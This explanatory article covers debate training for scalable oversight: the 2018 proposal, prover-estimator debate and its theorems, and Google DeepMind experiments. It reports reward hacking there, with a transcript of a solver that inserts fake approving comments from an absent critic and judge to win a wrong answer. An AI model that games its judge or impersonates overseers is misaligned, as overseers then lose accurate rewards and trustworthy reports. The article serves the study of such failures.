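# Degenerate strategies in debate training: exploited judges and uninformative play

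## How debate training works and what makes a strategy degenerate

Debate training trains AI systems, in practice language models, by having them argue. One model proposes an answer to a question, a second model (often a copy of the first) attacks it, and a judge decides who wins. The winner earns reward, and training makes whatever the winner did more likely next time. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research concerned with supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check. The hope is that true arguments will mostly win. A strategy is degenerate if it does not help the judge find the truth but training rewards it or leaves it in place.

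Debate is needed because trustworthy rewards are scarce. A program can score a maths problem with a known answer, or code that comes with tests, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts such verifiable rewards among the main drivers of recent progress. Much of what people want from AI cannot be checked this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about experiments at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that should write maintainable code, not just code that passes its tests. They add that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments), so people cannot judge each attempt quickly. A judge who cannot verify an answer alone may still be able to follow an argument about it, provided the argument narrows to a point small enough to check.

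### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until a human reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent maximises its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one path through the tree of possible arguments instead of listing every consideration for and against Bali. Because each side attacks where the other is weakest, that path is evidence about the whole tree.

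In the mathematical version, the narrowing is exact. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree only about whether one number is prime. For a number with *n* binary digits, this takes about *n* rounds, whereas checking every candidate would take 2ⁿ steps. The judge only adds, subtracts and tests one number. Irving and his co-authors proved that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They offered this as an analogy and did not expect real models to solve all such problems.

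The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which its authors say must be tested in each setting. If it holds, they hoped that two agents playing as well as they can would both tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and that self-play (training a model against copies of itself) could find such play and stay there. In their experiment, two agents, one of them assigned to lie, revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% in debate. The agents chose their pixels by searching through possible moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether learning agents would find the same play.

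It also left open how good a judge has to be. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they already want to believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development was true, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not improve when a single adviser argued for one side. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. The debaters had no debate training, so these figures describe where training would start. The mixed results for model judges are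 still a concern for the method, because training needs so many verdicts that the judge is nearly always a model.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's policy to make outputs with higher rewards more probable. The policy is the rule, stored in the model's weights, that turns an input into probabilities over possible outputs.

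*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, describes a complete training loop of this kind. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards. The paper uses competition mathematics, but a much easier problem, 37 × 48, is enough to show the steps. A model acting as the solver calculates that 37 × 50 is 1,850, subtracts 64 for 37 × 2, and answers 1,786. The same model, given a different prompt, then acts as the critic. It reads the question and the solution and objects that 37 × 2 is 74, which would make the answer 1,776. A smaller model, the judge, reads all of this and votes on whether the solver's final answer is correct.

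Kenton's team sampled the judge eight times and averaged the votes, which gives a smoother signal than a single vote. If two of the eight votes accept the answer, the solver's reward *r* is 0.25 and the critic's is 1 − *r*, or 0.75. The system samples several solutions to the same question to learn which do better, and it trains the critic by sampling several critiques of one fixed solution. About half of each batch trains each role, and both halves update the same weights. The opponent and the judge see a player's visible text but not its private reasoning.

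The judge in this loop is frozen, meaning that its weights never change, and the reward never uses correct answers. Both features affect everything that can go wrong in the loop. Kenton and colleagues had reference answers, but in the debate runs they used them only to measure what training had done. Correct answers are left out of the reward deliberately, because anyone who had them could reward the solver for matching them and would not need a debate. Without them, a mistaken verdict changes the trained weights exactly as a sound one does.

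People can also use debate without training, by letting two finished models argue and reading the result before making a decision. In debate training, the argument serves to make the reward accurate, so that the model learns to give good answers when nobody is arguing with it. Once training is over, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the solver's first answer, and the 2018 proposal likewise allowed the game to stop after the opening answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also hope that accurate rewards will stop models from picking up a general habit of getting round their users' intentions, which they might learn if doing so earned them reward.

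On this view, the protocol can still be working when the critic lies, much as a defence lawyer argues hard for a guilty client, provided the pressure improves the solver's answers. That standard is defensible, but it makes a bad critic easy to excuse and doesn't show when the critic's tricks begin to corrupt the solver's reward.

### Good play may exist without training finding it

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. Two players are in equilibrium when each plays a best response to the other, so neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Most debate theory concerns equilibria. In the formal game of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first player's expected payoff is the probability *p* that the judge accepts, and the second player's is 1 − *p*. If a problem has a valid protocol, the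 player on the correct side has a strategy that secures a high payoff whatever the opponent does and that a computer with limited time can carry out. The usual justification for training by self-play is that honesty is rewarded, so a process that follows the reward should lead to honest play.

A theoretical guarantee for debate is about which strategies exist, and training still has to find one. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe. The developer would need to show that the system makes few mistakes near equilibrium and, separately, that training has come close to equilibrium. They expect long training to get there in general, because it rewards good play. Their main concern is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward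 strategies so that training will not reinforce them. They have ideas for ruling this out but no established method.

Training can miss good play even without such resistance. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the players do not know the judge's standard in advance. Questions arrive one after another, and the players see a single verdict on each but never the true answer. The paper constructs cases in which two adversarial players cannot learn the truth at all, while two cooperating players learn it after a constant number of mistakes. It also shows that for every constant *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes or more when the judge errs in *k* rounds. In ordinary online learning, where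 the learner sees the labels, *k* bad labels add only about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. These are constructed worst cases, and they don't tell us how often real training meets anything similar. They do show that having a good strategy in the game doesn't guarantee a good result from learning, even with a nearly perfect judge.

### Measuring change and measuring belief

Researchers measure how much training has changed a model by computing the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting model. They sample outputs from the trained policy, divide each output's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Zero means that the two behave identically. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 1,776, and the starting model gives it in 60% of attempts and 1,786 in the other 40%. If training moves the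 split to 90 and 10, the KL divergence over the two answers is about 0.23. If training moves it the wrong way, to 10 and 90, the KL divergence is about 0.55. A large value is therefore no evidence that the model has improved.

Other measures apply when a model states probabilities instead of a verdict, as in the prover–estimator protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match the facts over many claims, so that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 for "37 × 2 = 74" and 0.81 for "37 × 2 = 64". A calibrated model can still be uninformative. If half of all claims are true, a model that always answers 0.5 has perfect calibration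 and a Brier score of 0.25, but it lacks resolution, the degree to which its probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

### Exploitation, uninformative play and failure to learn

Accounts of failed debate training often confuse three outcomes: the models exploit errors, they collapse into uninformative play, or they learn very little. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first two from one set of experiments, and anyone assessing those results also has to consider the third. The multiplication question can illustrate all three.

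Exploitation raises a player's reward without making the answers more accurate. If a judge gives too much weight to claims of checking, for example, the solver learns to drop its working and write "1,786, confirmed by two independent methods". This answer wins seven of the eight votes and raises the reward to 0.875, but it is still wrong. Exploitation that relies on the judge's errors is called judge hacking. A critic can do it too, by calling a correct answer of 1,776 a catastrophic blunder until the judge gives way. Because the two rewards always add up to 1, successful hacking by the critic lowers the solver's reward. Kenton and colleagues clearly observed hacking by the solver in a comparison run without a critic, where reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

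In uninformative play, neither player has to be winning. Suppose the judge can use an objection only if it points to a specific line of working. The solver has settled into writing only a number, and the critic into writing "the arithmetic is wrong" whatever the number is. The judge accepts 1,776 in four of eight votes, and 1,786 also in four of eight. If only the solver changes and starts showing its working, the critic's stock objection still doesn't point to a line, so the votes don't change. If only the critic changes and tries to be specific, there is no line to point to. Neither player gains by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the messages carry no information about which answer is right.

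Correct verdicts would not rule this out. A judge that can multiply will accept 1,776 and reject 1,786 even if the messages are empty. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) make the related point that honest debaters can reach the same correct verdict while choosing which true claims to present and in what order. The judge's accuracy is therefore separate from how much it learned from the debate.

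In a failure to learn, behaviour hardly changes. Before training, the solver gets 37 × 2 wrong in four attempts out of ten, and after a hundred updates it still does. Its reward varies with sampling luck, and the KL divergence stays near zero. The judge may be sound, and the critic's remark that 37 × 2 is 74 may be exactly what the judge needs. But the rewards may be too noisy to learn from, or the model may never produce a better answer to reinforce. A flat KL divergence does not prove failure by itself, since a solver that already gave the correct answer, 1,776, every time would have nothing to learn on this question. A failure to learn can also look like uninformative play if the starting model writes vague critiques and keeps writing them. The difference is that in a failure to learn, a sharper critique would have earned more reward, but the model did not learn to write one.

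## How prover–estimator debate rewards the correction of wrong probabilities

In the prime-counting game of the 2018 proposal, the critic can always name the half whose count is wrong, but a critic with limited computing power may know that an argument contains an error and still be unable to find it. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that human debaters could often create this situation on purpose, and they called the results obfuscated arguments. Prover–estimator debate is meant to stop such arguments from winning. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. By design, the prover then earns reward by showing where those probabilities are wrong.

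### Flaws that neither side can find

When a number of several hundred digits is the product of two large primes, a fast test shows that it is not prime, but no known efficient method finds its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by splitting the range from 2 to its square root into two parts and claiming that neither part contains a factor. Exactly one part does contain a factor, but an opponent who could reliably say which would have a method for factoring the number. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. After twenty rounds, the chosen range is one of about a million, only one of which contains a factor. The judge checks only the chosen range and almost certainly finds nothing wrong.

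Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would mislead anyone, because the honest debater could explain that testing for primality is much easier than factoring. Their debates about physics worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and honest arguments did not look very different from these. Honest arguments already contained about thirty claims when less than half of the tree was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the simplest claims.

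Their method is easiest to see in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that nobody present can settle, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is not. The debater can split both assertions again in the same way, leaving one false assertion among four, then one among eight. An honest opponent can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound proof.

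The 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument, which recursive debate was meant to make unnecessary.

### The moves and the rewards

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* keeps the recursion and changes who has to find the error. The prover opens by answering a yes-or-no question. The estimator states its probability that the answer is yes, and the protocol draws a provisional answer at random with that probability. If the draw matches the prover's answer, the prover earns a small starting reward. The debate then runs through rounds numbered downwards from *d* to 0. In each round above 0:

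1. The prover declares the estimator's current probability *p* for the claim under debate too low (*a* = +1), too high (*a* = −1) or about right (*a* = 0).
2. The prover splits the claim into *q* subclaims. A fixed rule computes whether the claim holds from whether the subclaims do.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It may make them depend on one another, for instance by stating that exactly one of the ten is false.
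4. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for every subclaim from those probabilities and applies the rule. The result, *m*, is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
5. The prover receives *r*ᵏ × *a* × (*m* − *p*), where *k* is the round number, and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the claim under debate in the next round.

In round 0 the claim is simple enough for the oracle (in practice, human judgement) to decide, and the oracle's verdict replaces *m*. The prover has to give its evidence again without seeing the rest of the debate, to keep it from tailoring that evidence to the path the debate took.

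The reward ratio *r* is below 1, so the weight *r*ᵏ grows as the round number *k* falls, from *r*ᵈ⁺¹ for the starting reward to 1 in the last round. In the middle rounds, the prover bets that the estimator's new probabilities will disagree with its old one in a particular direction. Only the last round compares a probability with anything outside the game.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, knowing that the follower will play a best response to it. Here the prover is the leader and the estimator is the follower. For training, the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for every prover update, so that the prover always learns against an estimator that has adapted to its current strategy.

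### One debate with numbers

Suppose the claim is 37 × 48 = 1,776. The prover supports it with two subclaims, 37 × 50 = 1,850 and 37 × 2 = 74, and the claim is true if both subclaims are. There is one round of splitting, so *d* = 1. Let *r* = 1/2.

The estimator opens with a probability of 0.5, which is too low. The random draw agrees with the prover half the time, so the expected starting reward is 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.125. The prover says "too low" and presents its two subclaims. The estimator gives the first a probability of 1 and the second a probability of 0.8, so both come out true in 80% of draws. The prover's expected reward for the round is 1/2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. The prover then picks the subclaim 37 × 2 = 74, where the estimator's probability is furthest from the truth, and says "too low" again. The oracle confirms the subclaim, and the prover receives a reward of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

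The prover's total expected reward is 0.475. An estimator that had given a probability of 1 throughout would have lost only the full starting reward of 0.25, so it lost another 0.225 through its wrong probabilities. Hiding the error more carefully helps the estimator only a little. It could give each subclaim 0.75 and state that they are never both false. Both would then be true half the time, which matches the opening 0.5, and the prover earns nothing in the middle round. But the prover now earns 0.25 in the last round, for a total of 0.375, so the estimator would still have done better with accurate probabilities.

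The prover gains nothing on average from obfuscation here. Suppose it claims that a composite number is prime and offers ten ranges, one of which contains a factor that neither player can locate. The estimator first gives the number zero probability of being prime. It then gives each range a 0.9 chance of containing no factor and states that exactly one range does contain one, which is consistent with its first estimate. If the prover picks a range and says the estimate is "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. The estimator doesn't need to find the factor, because its probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty.

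### What the theorems promise

The honest prover's guarantee depends on how errors in the subclaims add up. Call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims, each taken on its own, can produce an error of at most ρε in the probability of the main claim, however the subclaims depend on one another. In symbols, with *z*ᵢ the correct answer (0 or 1) to subclaim *i* and *z* the correct answer to the main claim:

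if |*p*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*, then |P(*m* = 1) − *z*| ≤ ρε.

The protocol sets *r* = 1/ρ, and the multiplication argument has ρ = 2, so *r* was 1/2 above. That value would be too large for an argument with ten steps that must all hold. The estimator could give each step 0.95, state that at most one is false, and still claim 0.5 overall. It would gain 0.125 at the start and lose only 0.05 at the end. With *r* set to 1/10, the estimator would no longer gain overall from this lie.

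*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* studies ρ, which is called fractional block sensitivity in the study of Boolean functions. A true claim that needs all of its *q* subclaims has ρ = *q*. A true claim that needs only a majority of its *q* pieces of evidence, where *q* is odd and all the pieces are true, has ρ = 2*q*/(*q* + 1), which is always less than 2.

The completeness half of the first theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* concerns an honest prover that has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. The prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator, however powerful. If each of these two conditions holds for a fraction 1 − γ of questions, the bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ.

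Soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every strategy *A* of the prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff below

P(*A* answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as one likes. This half needs neither stability nor subclaims that anyone can answer. A smaller η requires a larger estimator, with a size on the order of *q* × 2³*�* × *n* × *d*²/η² for a question of length *n*, where the exponent is 3*q*. The estimator is therefore comparable in cost to the prover only if each claim has few subclaims.

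Together, the two halves reduce the prover's reward for wrong answers. The paper deduces that in any approximate equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. The small number ε bounds how often the assumptions fail and, after scaling by the size of the honest reward, how far play may be from exact equilibrium.

The proof shows that a small, good estimator exists for each fixed prover. It builds the estimator by repeatedly finding a test on which the prover can tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, then correcting them. Each correction needs the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, and the paper states that nobody can run the procedure. The proof therefore doesn't provide a way to train the estimator, and it doesn't cover a prover that keeps changing, as it does in training.

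The theorem has also changed. The 2025 version defined stability using each subclaim's probability given how earlier subclaims had come out, which led to an error in the main result. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now co-authors, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's probability on its own, as described above.

### Barnes's objection

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes commented that she admired the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. Her original difficulty was telling a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A protocol can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then loses those honest arguments too.

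She saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because honest debaters usually have a compact and stable argument available. The second was that a better protocol might identify when the debaters would know where a flaw lay if there were one. For example, a mathematician's concepts can let them see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even when a full proof in elementary steps would be long.

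Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, agreed with her. He added that most later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem, and that he wanted more trials with people and better datasets. Jacob Pfau, who works on debate but is not a co-author of the protocol, asked why the result should not count for more. He suggested that if obfuscation threatens only completeness, that would be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem, and that the protocol did not solve the examples in her 2020 post.

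The result matters for training because it removes the reward for obfuscating, but Barnes is right that it doesn't rescue the long honest arguments that made the problem serious. She also noted that the 2025 definition seemed to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition admits these arguments, but the honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as they get longer. Suppose an argument has *T* steps that must all hold, and the prover halves it in each round. Then ρ is 2, *d* is log₂ *T*, and the guaranteed reward is 1/(2*T*). For a million steps, that is about one two-millionth, while the last round alone can change the payoff by as much as 1. A training signal that small would be very hard to detect. This calculation is consistent with what Barnes and Christiano suspected in 2020, that debate could verify only arguments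 that were small relative to the computation used in training.

### When the evidence shares a flaw

The 2025 definition was stricter because it required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrink on the way up. The paper met this requirement by replacing each simple claim with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. If each piece is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over three pieces is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a vote over eleven is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

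*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 post, analyses what happens when the errors are not independent. It was written by someone who does not work on debate protocols, and it notes that nobody who does had checked the argument. If all eleven pieces rest on one assumption that is false 10% of the time, each piece still has an error rate of 10%, so checking pieces one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, and more evidence of the same kind doesn't help. Weak correlation also matters. If every pair of errors has correlation *c*, then *s* pieces are equivalent to *s*/(1 + (*s* − 1)*c*) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/*c*, or 100 when *c* is 0.01.

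This arithmetic is sound, but the post is wrong to treat its shared assumption as the worst case if only the error rate of each piece is fixed. A shared flaw that spoils just six of the eleven pieces, chosen at random, can occur 18.3% of the time while each piece keeps its 10% error rate, so the majority also fails 18.3% of the time. A judge who knew the right answers to some past questions could detect such a flaw by looking for pieces of evidence that failed together. The post proposes an audit of this kind, but concedes that a patient prover could behave well until it had earned trust.

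The 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* already stated that no number of questions to the oracle can establish independence, and it left open how a judge could do so. It also acknowledged that safety was at stake, since a majority vote gives the same result as the original argument only if the evidence really is independent.

The corrected theorem drops the majority-vote construction that the post targeted. Stability now allows for any dependence between the subclaims. The 18.3% above is exactly what ρ = 2 × 11/12 permits when each probability is off by 0.1. Correlated errors in the estimator's probabilities therefore no longer break the honest prover's guarantee. But if the oracle accepts eleven pieces of evidence because it shares the one false assumption they all rest on, an estimator that accurately predicts the oracle's verdicts will give that evidence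 high probabilities, and the debate will endorse a false claim whatever the value of ρ.

### When exploiting errors stops being useful

The sources on this protocol do not define when exploiting the estimator is a fault, so the distinction here is an inference from the reward rule. Suppose the estimator gives a probability of 0.6 to simple arithmetic claims, 90% of which are true. A prover that calls them underestimated gains 0.3 on average whenever one reaches the last round. The estimator can end its loss by raising its probability to 0.9. This kind of exploitation is the intended pressure on the estimator, because the prover's gain disappears as the estimator learns.

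This pressure corrects the estimator only if the prover is skilled. When the correct probability is 0.9, a Brier score would reward the estimator most for stating 0.9, but the reward in this protocol rises or falls in proportion to the stated probability. If the prover always says "too low", the estimator does best by stating 1, so it learns to be overconfident. It learns to stop at 0.9 only if the prover, which sees the probability before responding, says "too high" whenever the probability exceeds 0.9.

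Exploitation becomes degenerate when the estimator cannot learn from it, most simply because its weights are frozen or it learns more slowly than the prover. In a debate with *d* = 5 and ρ = 2, the prover can earn at most 1/64, or about 0.016, for its opening answer. Steering the debate to one of those underrated arithmetic claims earns 0.3, nearly twenty times as much. The prover can often earn both rewards, but when a wrong answer makes misjudged claims easier to reach, the rewards favour the wrong answer. Soundness does not rule this out, because it guarantees only that some estimator can keep the prover's payoff low, and a frozen estimator may not be able to.

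A biased judge can make the estimator's loss permanent even if the estimator learns perfectly. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined a judge who finds claims with positive sentiment probable and claims with negative sentiment improbable. Suppose this judge accepts a claim in cheerful wording but rejects the same claim in gloomy wording. The estimator has to commit to a probability before the prover chooses the wording. An estimate of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other estimate is further off for one of the two wordings. The estimator then loses reward either when it changes its estimate to suit the wording or when the judge rules. Irving replied that systematic bias can make the underlying human judgements unsafe before training begins, and that protocols might be able to handle only some kinds of bias.

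The estimator may also lack information that the prover has. Irving told another commenter that the protocol needs a "B knows what A knows" condition, where A is the prover and B is the estimator. He expected the condition to hold if the two are similar models and the estimator can read the prover's thoughts or context, and to fail if the prover is a very different or stronger model. The training loop of Kenton and colleagues would not meet this condition without changes, because it hides each player's private reasoning from its opponent.

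A prover could use such a gap to win on claims that have no bearing on the question. Suppose it secretly picks two large primes and multiplies them. Among the subclaims for its real argument, it includes a statement about the last digit of the smaller prime, and it tosses a coin to decide whether to make the statement true. The estimator's best probability is 0.5. Over many such statements, that probability is perfectly calibrated, but the prover knows whether it is too high or too low for each one and gains 0.5 each time it reveals the factors to the oracle.

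In the formal protocol, a fixed rule determines how subclaims bear on the claim, and a strict rule could exclude this sort of padding. In the soundness proof, the estimator can also query the prover's strategy, so a secret that the strategy can reproduce does not protect the prover. A debate in ordinary language has neither safeguard unless its designers add one. Even if the estimator learned to handle last digits, the prover could switch to another kind of secret, and the estimator would keep correcting its probabilities without getting better at judging the questions the debate was supposed to answer.

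## How a solver learns to exploit a fixed judge

Unlike an estimator that keeps learning, which can at least close the gaps a prover finds in it, a frozen judge keeps its errors throughout training. If it gives too much credit to a certain phrase at the start, it still does so at the end, and the solver has all of training to find that phrase.

### Why a shared error is easier to learn than mathematics

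Suppose training covers 1,000 multiplication questions, and 37 × 2 comes up in five of them. If the solver learns to get 37 × 2 right, its reward on those five might rise from 0.25 to 1, which adds less than 0.004 to its average reward. Writing "confirmed by two independent methods" under every answer might gain only 0.1 per question, but it does so on all 1,000, so it raises the average by 0.1, more than 25 times as much.

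The updates favour the phrase for the same reason. Whenever some attempts at a question contain the phrase and others don't, those with it tend to score higher, and the update makes the phrase more likely on every other question as well. This can happen without the solver planning to deceive anyone, as long as it writes the phrase by chance now and then.

Testing a judge before training can therefore overstate how reliable it will be later. For example, a judge might accept 10% of wrong answers without the phrase but 90% of wrong answers with it. If the phrase appears in 1% of wrong answers, the judge accepts about 11% of them overall, which looks respectable. If training raises that 1% to 90%, the same judge accepts 82% of wrong answers.

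Model judges make errors that recur from question to question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges preferred longer arguments even when these were worse, favoured answers in certain positions, and were overconfident. They also sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to. *RRM*, a set of Google DeepMind slides by Liu, Xiong and colleagues, describes a similar weakness in reward models, which learn to score answers from examples of preferred and rejected responses. These models struggle to separate what makes an answer good for its particular prompt from features such as length, formatting and emojis. A judge that is prompted rather than trained this way can have the same weakness.

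### Three ways to reward the same model

Kenton and colleagues could watch a solver find such errors because they knew the right answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of a private set of competition problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and kept the other half for validation. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the judge was weaker than the model it supervised.

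They compared three sources of reward:

| Type of run | What sets the solver's reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver only | The frozen judge reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | The frozen judge reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Ground truth | A program compares the final answer with the reference answer | 1 | 77.3% |

The ground-truth run shows roughly what the model could achieve with error-free rewards.

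To detect reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task), the team tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

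A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If the solver then becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might accept 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96, while the judge's MCC drops to 0.20. The judge is still right 72% of the time because most answers are correct, so its raw accuracy understates the damage.

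### What the solver learned to write

The solver-only runs followed this pattern, except that accuracy did not stay level. On the validation problems, reward kept rising and the judge's MCC declined steadily, while accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The solver learned to insert fake comments into its solutions in which the judge, or a critic that did not exist in these runs, approved of the answer. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on mathematical shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

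One of the published transcripts, from past the halfway point, shows how this works. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile one at a time, and the secretary types from the top whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the orders in which the remaining letters might be typed after lunch. The solver correctly observes that any subset of letters 1 to 7 may be left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, but it then assumes that letter 9 always arrives before anything else is typed, and answers 128. Letter 9 could also be typed before lunch or arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, so the correct total over all the subsets is 704.

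The solver keeps writing after it reaches its answer. It reports that "Bob can't find flaws", though Bob, the critic, is absent. It adds several approving remarks as if from a judge, calls the question an "Easy win" and repeats that its reasoning has to be legible "to be rewarded". That last phrase comes almost word for word from its prompt, which tells it to expect scrutiny from an opponent named Bob and to convince a judge. The prompt may have suggested whom to impersonate.

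The real judge accepted the answer, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language. It repeated the calculation of 2⁷ and called the reasoning sound, although its summary had letter 9 typed last and the solution had it typed first. Over the solver-only runs, the judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights never changed, so this change must have come from the solver's text.

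When the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the solver hacked it faster. In their post, Kenton and colleagues write that every solver-only setup they tried ended in hacking. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training prevents it. Their experiments fit this hypothesis but cover only competition mathematics and closely related judges. A more capable judge might only delay hacking, or it might err so rarely that solving the task becomes the easier way to earn reward.

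### How much the critic helped

With a critic in the game, the solver's reward rose less, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Late in training, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not show the same hacking as before. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of the critiques to get this result, because the critic came to dominate the game in early experiments without a limit.

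Debate raised peak accuracy modestly, by 2.1 percentage points over the solver-only runs. Ground-truth rewards raised it by 4.7 points, so debate recovered about 45% of that gain. The team does not know exactly why the peak was higher, but guesses that the solver keeps learning mathematics for longer when the judge continues to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

They rightly attach more importance to accuracy holding up. Someone with reference answers could stop a solver-only run at its peak accuracy and lose only those two points. Without those answers, one couldn't tell from the reward when to stop, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls.

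The 45% figure is uncertain because it rests on only three solver-only runs, four debate runs and one ground-truth run. Three of the debate runs used different word limits for the critic, and the fourth used a different prompt. The team pooled them after checking that they behaved similarly. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval (73.7%), debate would have recovered 23% of the gap. If instead the ground-truth peak were at the lower end of its interval (75.9%), debate would have recovered 66%.

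The paper also gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. The team acknowledges that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent, although they tend to succeed or fail together.

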